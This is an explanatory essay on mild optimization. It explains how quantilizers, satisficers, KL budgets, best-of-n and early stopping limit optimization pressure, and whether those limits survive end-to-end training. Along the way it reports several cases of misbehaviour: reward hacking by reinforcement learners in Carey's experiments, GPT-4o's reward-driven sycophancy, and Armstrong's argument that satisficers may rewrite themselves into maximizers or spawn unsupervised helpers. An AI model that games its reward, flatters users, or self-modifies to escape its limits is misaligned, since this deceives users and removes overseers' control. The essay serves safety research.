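# Do Limits on Optimization Pressure Still Work When Agents Are Trained End to End?

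## What is mild optimization, and what does end-to-end training change?

Mild optimization is an approach to designing artificial agents that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so an agent usually works toward a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Doing better on the stand-in also means doing better on the goal, but only up to a point. Beyond that, a higher score may no longer mean a better result, and errors in the stand-in do more harm the harder the agent optimizes. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit how hard an agent optimizes. Some of them began as rules for an idealized agent that lists its options, scores them and chooses. The agents that companies now build are mostly neural networks that learn from feedback, and nobody writes out the rule by which they choose.

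A 2025 chatbot update shows how a stand-in for a goal can stop matching the goal itself. On April 25, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its offline tests had looked good,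 and the users who tried the model had seemed to like it.

### The basic terms

The clicks were part of a *proxy reward*, the measurable score developers use to train or select an agent. The *true reward* is what the designers want, which the proxy reward only approximates. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is a reply. The *base policy* is the trusted or pretrained policy that a limit uses as its reference point for measuring departure, and its actions form the *base distribution*. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process favours high proxy reward over what the base policy would do.

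In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) says the characteristic sign of *over-optimization* is that expected proxy reward rises from one step to the next while expected true reward falls. *Reward hacking* is broader and covers any high proxy reward that an agent gets in a way the designers did not want, even if true reward stays level.

The wiki entry *Mild optimization* uses the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops. Capping the agent's score does not produce this behaviour. If the agent scores 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still outranks one with a 0.999 chance. A maximizer would therefore prefer to turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that raised the chance slightly further. Telling the agent to keep its side effects low has a similar weakness, because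 an agent that minimizes side effects as hard as it can tends to exploit any flaw in how they are measured.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the usual intuition for why less optimization pressure should help: reward hacking takes more pressure to discover than the desired behaviour does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but a picker who optimizes as hard as possible for a flawed standard may end up choosing only among bad apples.

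*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a similar formal result. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. Yet for any amount of information, there is some proxy that lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the level people had already reached. The result shows that such a proxy exists but doesn't show how to design one.

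The intuition that hacks are hard to find can also be wrong in some cases. Wahi computed a small model with five possible outputs in which the proxy overrates a worthless output that the base policy already produces half the time. Selecting on that proxy lowered true reward from the start. Mild optimization would have kept the loss small, but no amount of optimization pressure would have produced a gain.

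### Measuring departure from the base policy

Two measures of departure from a base policy recur in work on these limits. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case that illustrates both. The base policy produces outputs A and B with probability 0.49 each and C with probability 0.02. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the proxy correctly ranks A above B but ranks C, the rarest and worst output, highest.

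A *ratio cap* limits how many times more likely any action can become than it was under the base policy. With a cap of 10, the probability of output C can rise from 0.02 to at most 0.20. The policy that earns the most proxy reward under that cap gives C a probability of 0.20 and A the remaining 0.80.

*KL divergence* is an average where the ratio cap is a maximum. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

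KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

with the sum running over all outputs y. For the policy just described, the log-ratio is ln(0.80/0.49) = 0.49 for A and ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 for C. Output B has probability zero and contributes nothing. Weighting by the new probabilities gives 0.80 × 0.49 + 0.20 × 2.30 = 0.85 nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to 1.23 bits.

Repeating the calculation with other caps gives a small example of over-optimization. Each row shows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward under one cap.

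| Ratio cap | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.96, 0, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 10 | 0.80, 0, 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 50 | 0, 0, 1 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Proxy reward rises with each row of the table. True reward peaks at a cap of 2, where the policy has dropped B and barely uses C, and then falls sharply.

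*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) treats KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as members of one family of divergences, with orders 1 and infinity. Divergence never falls as the order rises, so capping the ratio at c guarantees a KL divergence of at most ln c. A small KL divergence can still allow a large ratio, which matters if a single action could be disastrous. If an action's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and all other probabilities shrink in proportion, that action becomes 10,000 times likelier, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats.

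### Five limits

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy reward. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* explains that the base distribution might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. A *satisficer*, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s, accepts any option whose expected score passes a threshold. The other three limits are common in machine learning. *Early stopping* ends training before the proxy reward peaks. *Best-of-n* draws n samples from a policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A *KL budget* caps KL divergence from the base policy, though in practice developers often use a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as divergence grows instead of setting a cap.

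| Limit | What it bounds | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | How much likelier any action can become: at most 1/q times its base probability | In the decision rule |
| Satisficer | The lowest expected score the agent may accept; it sets no upper bound | In the decision rule |
| Early stopping | The amount of training on the proxy reward | During training |
| Best-of-n | The number of candidates compared, which keeps KL divergence at or below ln n − (n − 1)/n | When outputs are sampled |
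| KL budget | The average log-ratio between the new policy and the base policy | During training |

For a quantilizer, the KL divergence is the log of the ratio cap, so either one determines the other. Drawing from the top 1 percent of the base distribution makes each surviving action 100 times likelier, which gives a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Because the cap applies to every action, Taylor can bound a quantilizer's expected cost by a multiple of the base distribution's. Unlike the other rules in the table, the satisficer's rule permits mild optimization but doesn't require it, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success passes a threshold of 0.95 just as a modest plan does.

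In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers expect that making an agent a satisficer or quantilizer would significantly reduce its performance, because both decision rules restrict all of its planning. They do not expect either safeguard to be worth the lost performance. They also note that most designs of this kind had not yet been tried in frontier systems.

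### An explicit rule and a trained network

A programmer could write an approximate quantilizer in a few lines. The program draws a thousand candidate actions from the base policy, scores each with the proxy reward, keeps the ten best and picks one of those at random. Because the program does no other selection, a theorem about this rule applies almost exactly to the agent, as long as the candidates come from a trustworthy base policy.

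*End-to-end training* adjusts all of a network's weights using feedback on its outputs, without specifying how the network decides. In OpenAI's description of how it trains its chat models, developers present a prompt, rate the model's responses according to the reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. No step in this loop corresponds to the line of code that keeps the ten best. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* says that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". On that view, a high score strengthens whatever computation preceded it, and the network need not treat the score as a goal.

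The computation that training strengthens could be a table of habits or a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the standard vocabulary for the second possibility. It calls a system an *optimizer* if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. The training process is the *base optimizer*, since it searches through possible weights. A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned model, such as a neural network, that is itself an optimizer. The *base objective* is the criterion that training uses, and the *mesa-objective* is the criterion that the mesa-optimizer uses in its own search.

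The definition depends on a system's internal structure, which can't be determined from behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search; its designer did that. The objective a system learns can also differ from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and training scores can't distinguish the two unless some doors are a different colour.

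After training ends, the network's outputs depend on its weights, not on the base objective. If designers wrote mildness into the base objective, it therefore reaches the finished agent only to the extent that training encoded it in those weights. Hubinger and colleagues warn more generally that safety properties of the base objective may not transfer to a mesa-optimizer. In 2019 they considered the conditions under which mesa-optimizers arise very poorly understood, but experiments on learned planning have since provided some evidence about them.

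### Three ways a limit could fail

A limit on a trained agent can break down at three different points, and later sections test the five limits against each of them.

*Training may never instil the limit.* If developers reward a network for acting like a satisficer, it learns something that earns the reward on the training tasks, which may not be a general habit of settling for enough. A harmless episode at OpenAI shows that a learned behaviour can spread beyond the situations in which it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that one reward signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, tended to score responses higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Developers applied that signal only to training samples with the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common in those samples, they rose by nearly the same proportion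 in samples without the prompt.

The episode is only indirect evidence, because the goblins spread further than anyone intended, while the main worry about a limit is that it will not spread far enough. But it does show that rewarding a behaviour only in certain contexts does not guarantee that the behaviour will stay in those contexts. Best-of-n is not exposed to this kind of failure, because ordinary code outside the network draws and ranks the samples. Neither is early stopping, because the decision to stop training is also made outside the network.

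*The limit may hold but bound the wrong quantity.* A cap on training steps is easy to enforce, but the same number of steps can change one network a little and another a lot. KL divergence measures the change itself, but it can still mislead because the harm depends on where the proxy is wrong. In Wahi's counterexample, the base policy is equally likely to produce each of three worthless outputs, and the proxy mistakenly gives the second a reward of 1 and the others 0. The base policy therefore averages 0.33 in undeserved reward. A policy that shifts probability toward the first output can be 0.28 nats from the base and average only 0.15, while another only 0.013 nats away averages 0.40 because it shifts slightly toward the second output.

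*The limit may apply to the outer selection while the network still searches internally.* Suppose an idealized network compares 1,000 independent plans by proxy reward before each output and produces the best one. An outer best-of-16 step then keeps the highest-scoring of 16 such outputs. By the formula in the table, the outer step adds at most 1.84 nats of KL divergence relative to the network's own outputs. Relative to the plans the network started from, the whole process is best-of-16,000, for which the formula gives 8.68 nats.

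The bound on the outer step still holds in this example, but it measures departure from outputs that have already been heavily selected. This does little harm if people have independent reasons to trust the network's ordinary outputs, but a great deal if their trust depended on the number sixteen. *Mild optimization* sets the stricter standard that the optimizing power of any such internal process should count toward the agent's total. Tests at low pressure may also miss the problem. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries arising from a system's own optimization appear only once that optimization is powerful enough.

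## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and can one be trained?

Taylor's bound on a quantilizer's expected cost holds even if nobody knows where the proxy reward is wrong, but it requires a base policy whose own hidden costs are small. The bound applies to one exact probability distribution, which a trained network can only approximate.

### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer Q reweights the actions of a base policy, which takes action a with probability D(a). It ranks the actions from highest to lowest expected proxy reward. For a chosen fraction q between 0 and 1, it starts at the top and gives each action probability D(a)/q until the total reaches 1. The action at the threshold gets whatever probability is left, and the actions below it get none. When q = 1, Q matches the base policy. As q shrinks toward 0, Q approaches always taking the highest-scoring action that the base policy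 ever takes.

In the toy case with outputs A, B and C, the best policies under ratio caps of 2, 10 and 50 are exactly the quantilizers with q = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The bound holds whether ties between equally ranked actions are broken arbitrarily, as in Taylor's definition, or by dividing the probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities, as in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

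The proof is short. Every action above the threshold has Q(a) = D(a)/q by definition. The threshold action gets at most that much, because it and the actions above it have a combined base probability of at least q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c] / q.

Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions and q = 0.01. The quantilizer then causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if the disastrous action has the highest proxy reward. A maximizer with the same proxy would take that action every time.

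If the base policy proposes a dangerous plan once in a million times, all trivial variations on that plan share the one-in-a-million probability. A commenter on the introductory post *explained simply quantilizers* worried that a superintelligence could generate thousands of these variations and fill the top of the list with them. The worry is justified only if the superintelligence writes the list itself, since the list is then no longer a trusted base distribution. The same commenter suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile, to skip the very top. That band is also a tenth of the base distribution, so it has the same worst-case bound as the top tenth and a lower proxy reward.

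The base policy also affects whether a quantilizer will delegate its work to a maximizer. Building a maximizer can be an effective way for a satisficer to pass its threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution makes delegation very unlikely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can optimize roughly as much as a maximizer limited to outputs of under seven bits, and it is at most 100 times likelier to delegate than the base policy is. This bound offers little protection if the base policy is itself an agent that routinely hands work to other systems.

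### When a quantilizer is the best choice

Taylor also proved that if hidden cost is never negative, averages at most k under the base policy, and is otherwise unknown, no strategy earns more expected proxy reward than a quantilizer for the same limit on worst-case expected cost. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on the action whose probability the strategy has raised by the largest factor, so the expected cost is k times that factor. If the factor can be at most 1/q, a strategy earns the most proxy reward by raising the probabilities of the top-ranked actions by the full 1/q, as a quantilizer does.

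If a strategy takes even one action that the base policy never takes, there is no bound on the harm it can cause, because that action could do any amount of harm. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that some common compromises between optimizing and imitating therefore have no bound. When actions vary continuously, each individual action has a base probability of zero, so an agent that picks the one action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to demonstrations can do unlimited damage.

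Another commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* thinks the optimality theorem is the important part of Taylor's work, but notes that best-of-n sampling and an ideal KL constraint are optimal by other, similar criteria. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer a quantilizer only when people know the base policy is safe but can't describe the harms they want to avoid.

Carey examined what happens when the proxy can also underrate an action. Write the true reward as the proxy reward U(a) plus a hidden part I(a), and suppose that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base policy. If I(a) can never exceed some positive number c, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

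E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.1, each unit of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by nine units. The base policy's average may look acceptable only because hidden benefits offset hidden losses, and a quantilizer may drop the benefits while keeping the losses. If hidden losses are bounded but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either plain maximization or imitation. If neither is bounded, only imitation has any guarantee.

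### Choosing q

A lower q raises the expected proxy reward and loosens the bound on hidden cost. Suppose proxy rewards under the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, hidden benefits are impossible, and k = 0.005. The top fraction q then has an average proxy reward of 1 − q/2.

| q | Expected proxy reward | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
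| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5.000 | −4.0005 |

In this example the best choice is q = √(2k), or 0.1. If k were 0.5 or more, imitation would have the best guarantee.

Designers rarely know k. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, has proposed estimating the proxy's reliability with a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases of the kind it trained on. Designers would train a model of human utility on labelled examples and test it on new examples from the base distribution. A policy with a ratio cap of 1/q can multiply this error bound by at most 1/q, by the same argument as for hidden cost. The agent would then choose the distribution over policies that has the highest worst-case value across all utility functions that fit within the enlarged error bound.

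If the bound is on average absolute error, the best distribution is always a quantilizer, and the measured error determines q. Gillen's own version uses a model that also estimates its uncertainty. In that version, the best distribution sometimes leaves out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy. In both versions, a better model of human utility permits more optimization.

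Gillen worked this out on toy examples with an invented error bound. The utilities run from 0 to 1, which limits how much one rare error can matter. Without that limit, the estimate could miss the errors that matter most, because a test set of 10,000 examples has only a 1 percent chance of including something the base policy does once in a million times. Gillen later joined a team that investigated variations of the original quantilizer, and *AISC team report* (Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's work.

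### Repeated decisions

The guarantee weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes each of its decisions separately. With q = 0.1, each action can become up to 10 times as likely as under the base policy. These ratios multiply, so over 20 steps a particular sequence of actions, or *trajectory*, can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 actions, each of which the base policy takes with probability 0.1. The base policy completes the plan with probability 10⁻²⁰, but the step-by-step quantilizer completes it every time if the required action has the highest proxy reward at each step.

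The multiplication doesn't matter if the hidden harm from each decision is independent of the others. Each decision's expected harm is then at most 10 times the base policy's, and so is the total. The bound on the total fails when harm depends on a combination of steps. For example, a commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* notes that if an agent quantilizes each day of stock trading, correlations between days can multiply the risk.

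Quantilizing whole policies restores the original bound. The agent draws one complete policy from the top tenth and follows it throughout, so no trajectory's probability rises more than tenfold, and the 20-move plan has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁹. But this also leaves much less room for improvement. A tenfold increase spread evenly over 20 steps is a factor of 1.12 per step, which is equivalent to discarding only the worst 11 percent of actions at each step.

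Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, found another weakness in sampling whole policies. They study agents whose observed reward is wrong in a few *corrupt* states, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower. If many policies pass through the shower, the highest-scoring ones may all be different ways of collecting the same false reward, and choosing among them at random gains nothing. The ratio cap still holds, but it doesn't help because the base distribution already contains too many bad policies.

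The simple version of their remedy is an agent that visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, goes there and stays. They bound this agent's *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows which rewards are real. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that the agent can reach and remain in any state, that high-reward states are plentiful, and that at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt. With a suitable threshold, average regret per step is then at most 1 − (1 − √f)². For f = 0.001 this bound is about 0.06, while an agent that maximizes observed reward under the same conditions can have regret close to 1.

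Everitt and colleagues also ran the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and each goal tile was worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, a standard Q-learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.009, while quantilizing agents with three different thresholds averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With one goal tile, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Runs varied widely because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays on it.

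Few real tasks let an agent earn reward by staying in one place. For other tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a general agent that estimates the value of every stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) and then samples among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. They consider this agent impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computation.

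Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) showed that an algorithm can find one version of a quantilizer exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This version assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties attached to the states an agent visits. A *quantilal* policy maximizes expected proxy reward minus a charge. The charge depends on how often the new policy visits each state relative to the base policy, with later visits given less weight, and is calculated from the largest of these ratios. If the 20-move plan led to a state that the base policy almost never reaches, the charge would reflect the increase across all 20 moves.

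The algorithm needs a finite list of states and the probability of every transition between them, which nobody has for an agent that browses the web. Because the penalties apply to single states, they miss harm that comes from a combination of ordinary-looking states. Designers could include the whole history in each state, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the task.

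### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization with trained networks in three simulated environments, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit. People supplied demonstrations, Carey ranked them by proxy reward, and a network learned to imitate only the top fraction q. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

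| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | Position to the right | Minus one per time step, so finishing sooner is better | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the episode plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
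| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

Carey's description of the method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. A q of 0.01 leaves only about 38 demonstrations to learn from in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

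In all three environments, the reinforcement learner earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than it did. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also substantially outperformed plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

This is nearly the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for a guarantee, because the hidden part of its reward is a penalty and can never be positive. Hopper had no guarantee, but its proxy happened to be informative. Leaning forward went with better performance among the human demonstrations, so the top-ranked demonstrations were in fact better. The Video Pinball result does not contradict the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer will beat imitation on any particular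 hidden cost. But an exact quantilizer's proxy reward can't fall as q shrinks, and Carey's Video Pinball networks showed no clear trend in proxy reward, which suggests that they were poor approximations of the intended quantilizers.

### Why the guarantee does not cover a fitted network

Carey names two sources of error that the theorem leaves out. The designers have only samples from the base distribution, and the network only approximates the quantilizer. Even an approximation with a small average error, such as a small KL divergence, can break the bound, because it can still make some rare actions many times more likely than the quantilizer would.

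For the disaster with a base probability of one in a million and q = 0.01, the exact quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. Suppose a network behaves like the exact quantilizer 99.9 percent of the time and takes the disastrous action the other 0.1 percent. Its chance of disaster can be 11 in 10,000, yet its imitation loss is at most about 0.001 nats above the minimum, a difference too small to notice. Testing can't easily settle the matter either, because showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a disaster.

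Errors also build up over a sequence of actions. If a network doubles the intended probability ratio at each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole trajectory is too high by a factor of about a million.

The way an agent uses its network's predictions can cause a further departure. In Hopper, Carey's networks predicted a movement of −1, 0 or +1 for each joint, and the agent carried out the average of the prediction. If half the selected demonstrations push a joint one way and half the other, the average is no push, which perhaps no demonstrator chose. The theorem gives no bound for an action with a base probability of zero.

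### Can training produce a quantilizer?

A few lines of code can implement an approximate quantilizer without training one. For a language model, a commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests estimating the reward at a chosen percentile and then drawing outputs until one exceeds it; best-of-n sampling is a simpler approximation. At q = 0.01, the commenter's method takes about 100 draws per output. This is practical for short answers, but an agent that acts in the world can't carry out 100 trajectories and then keep one. It would need a reliable simulation, or plans detailed enough to score in advance.

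A trained quantilizer would avoid that cost by producing such outputs directly. *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought in June 2026, proposes training AIs to treat additional resources as less and less valuable. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter brought up Taylor's paper, Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal, called quantilization a cool idea but said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

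Designers can at least write down a training objective whose exact solution is a quantilizer. Let π₀ be the base policy and let L(y) be 1 if output y reaches the reward threshold and 0 if it does not. The policy π that maximizes

E_π[ln L(y)] − KL(π ‖ π₀)

is the base policy restricted to outputs that reach the threshold. The trouble is that ln 0 is minus infinity, so a single output below the threshold makes the objective infinitely bad, and training has nothing to improve on. Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization* (2025), a project proposal for the research programme AI Safety Camp, replaces the sudden step in L with a smooth S-shaped curve that gradually sharpens during training. In effect, extra reward counts for less and less once an output has passed the threshold.

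Smoothing alone does not remove the ratio cap. At the exact optimum, the probability ratio for output y is L(y) divided by the average of L under the base policy. Since L never exceeds 1, the ratio is at most 1 divided by that average, so the average replaces q in the cap.

Chance events cause more difficulty. Many of the base policy's trajectories that pass a high threshold may involve a lottery win. An agent that learns to copy the actions in those trajectories will buy lottery tickets, but it can't control whether they win. Kolb notes that an existing algorithm, soft Q-learning, includes a correction for this kind of risk-seeking, and expects that a quantilizer would ideally need further adjustments. The proposal contains no results, but it suggests trying the method on small language models, with a larger reward model standing in for true reward.

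At least one existing method for fine-tuning language models comes close to this idea. It replaces each response's reward with its quantile, a number from 0 to 1 that gives its rank among the base model's own responses to the same prompt. If training maximizes that quantile minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model, and ties are negligible, then at the exact optimum no response is more than 1/(λ(1 − e^(−1/λ))) times as likely as it is under the base model. For λ = 0.01 this cap is almost exactly 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but the probabilities fall gradually down the ranking instead of dropping to zero at a threshold.

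That cap, too, is guaranteed only at the exact optimum. The commenter who described the sampling method notes that PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, seems to have trouble reaching the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. A network that falls short of the optimum may have a lower average reward than the formula predicts and still give some rare response far more than 100 times its base probability.

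## Can an agent be trained to settle for good enough?

Unlike quantilization, whose guarantee depends on a trustworthy base policy, satisficing needs no base policy. The designers choose a score that would be good enough, and the agent looks for a way to reach it. Designers can build this threshold into an agent in at least three ways, and each leads to different behaviour.

### Three meanings of "good enough"

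Suppose an agent makes paperclips and its designers would be happy with about ten. They could have it maximize the expected value of a *capped utility function*, which counts paperclips up to ten and ignores the rest. They could set a *threshold on expected utility*, which makes the agent a satisficer that accepts any plan yielding at least nine paperclips on average. Or they could give it an *aspiration*, a target with both a minimum and a maximum, such as an average of nine to ten paperclips. The table applies these rules to four plans, each of which produces no paperclips if it fails.

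| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected capped count | Passes a threshold of 9? | Meets an aspiration of 9 to 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 99.9% chance of ten | 9.99 | 9.99 | Yes | Yes |
| Careful: 99.99% chance of ten | 9.999 | 9.999 | Yes | Yes |
| Vast factory: 99.999% chance of a million | 999,990 | 9.9999 | Yes | No |
| Long shot: one-in-a-million chance of ten million | 10 | 0.00001 | Yes | Yes |

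The agent with the capped utility builds the factory. The careful plan raises the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, which adds only 0.009 to the expected capped count, and the factory adds another 0.0009. Even that tiny gain is enough, because nothing in the utility function counts against the factory. Designers could penalize effort. If each tenfold cut in the risk of failure lowered utility by 0.005, the agent would choose the careful plan and not build the factory. That works only if the penalty covers all the harm the factory would do, and designers who could measure every harm would hardly need a cap. As Stuart Armstrong points out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), an agent with a bounded utility might also obsessively count the paperclips it already has.

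The satisficer accepts all four plans, and its rule doesn't determine which one it will carry out. The rule even permits deliberate waste. Arbital's *Other-izing*, a wiki entry on the search for a better rule than maximizing or satisficing, considers a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 that has found a policy worth 0.98. This agent could follow a worthless policy about 3 percent of the time and still meet the threshold.

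The aspiration excludes the factory but accepts the long shot, because it constrains only the average.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's main argument concerns satisficers that can rewrite their own code. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a different one. So for a utility function U,

E[U | a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists].

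A satisficer that needs a complicated strategy to reach its threshold could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer work out the strategy. This may be the simpler plan for an agent that can easily modify itself. Armstrong allows for one exception, in which other agents penalize an agent for being a maximizer.

Commenters on the post asked why a satisficer would bother to become a maximizer if it could already reach its threshold. One of them gave an example where it can't. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows that after winning she would accept the nine, because nine is enough, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will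 hold out for ten, and her expected total rises to 9, which meets the threshold.

Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and sticking to it. But the only strategy that averages nine is the one a maximizer would follow. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. A commenter replied that it would still be closer to an ordinary satisficer, because it can use its original rule to choose among strategies whenever several pass the threshold.

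A satisficer that can't edit its own code could instead build a maximizer to help it. The maximizer might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had what it needed. Another commenter pointed out that the helper could be dangerous without being a maximizer, since a paperclip-making machine that copies itself would be bad enough.

Armstrong infers that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless exceptionally well-programmed criteria stop them from becoming maximizers. The inequality alone doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable whenever any plan is. If an ordinary plan also meets the threshold, the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest requests because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition.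 A satisficer's danger therefore depends on how hard its target is to reach by ordinary means and on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

In a trained network, training determines that choice, and nobody writes it down. The network can come to maximize without rewriting itself. *Mild optimization* observes that at many steps in an agent's thinking, taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one. A network could settle for an adequate final answer and still maximize at several of the steps leading to it.

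### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Armstrong's argument is about whether an agent will keep its way of making decisions when it can change it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent *reflectively stable* in some respect if it will build only successors that think the same way in that respect. *Reflective consistency* is weaker and requires only that the agent approve of a successor like itself. Yudkowsky considers a satisficer consistent but not stable, because it will approve another satisficer but may also approve a maximizer. Stability alone does not make an agent safe. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in that respect, since it builds only successors that care about paperclips.

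In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong argues that satisficers aren't even consistent, since in some situations they will prefer to become maximizers. Sally's game show is one of these situations, because a satisficer approves of staying as it is when that meets the threshold, and Sally's expected 8.5 is below it.

Adding a ceiling on expected utility removes a satisficer's most direct route to maximization. With only a minimum threshold, maximizing is always compatible with satisficing, because if any plan passes the threshold, the plan with the highest expected utility does too (Armstrong, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, 2017). An agent that must keep expected utility within a range, which Armstrong calls a *doubly bounded satisficer*, usually can't become a maximizer because it would overshoot the range. Armstrong claims only that this agent does not turn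 into a maximizer directly. It could still build a helper that tries as hard as possible to land within the range.

A quantilizer largely avoids the problem if its base policy rarely delegates, because its ratio cap keeps delegation rare too. But if the base policy hands one task in a hundred to a powerful optimizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do so every time. According to *Mild optimization*, the cap also tends to keep a quantilizer from reaching very good long-run outcomes if they are improbable under the base policy.

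### What Turner and Tadepalli prove

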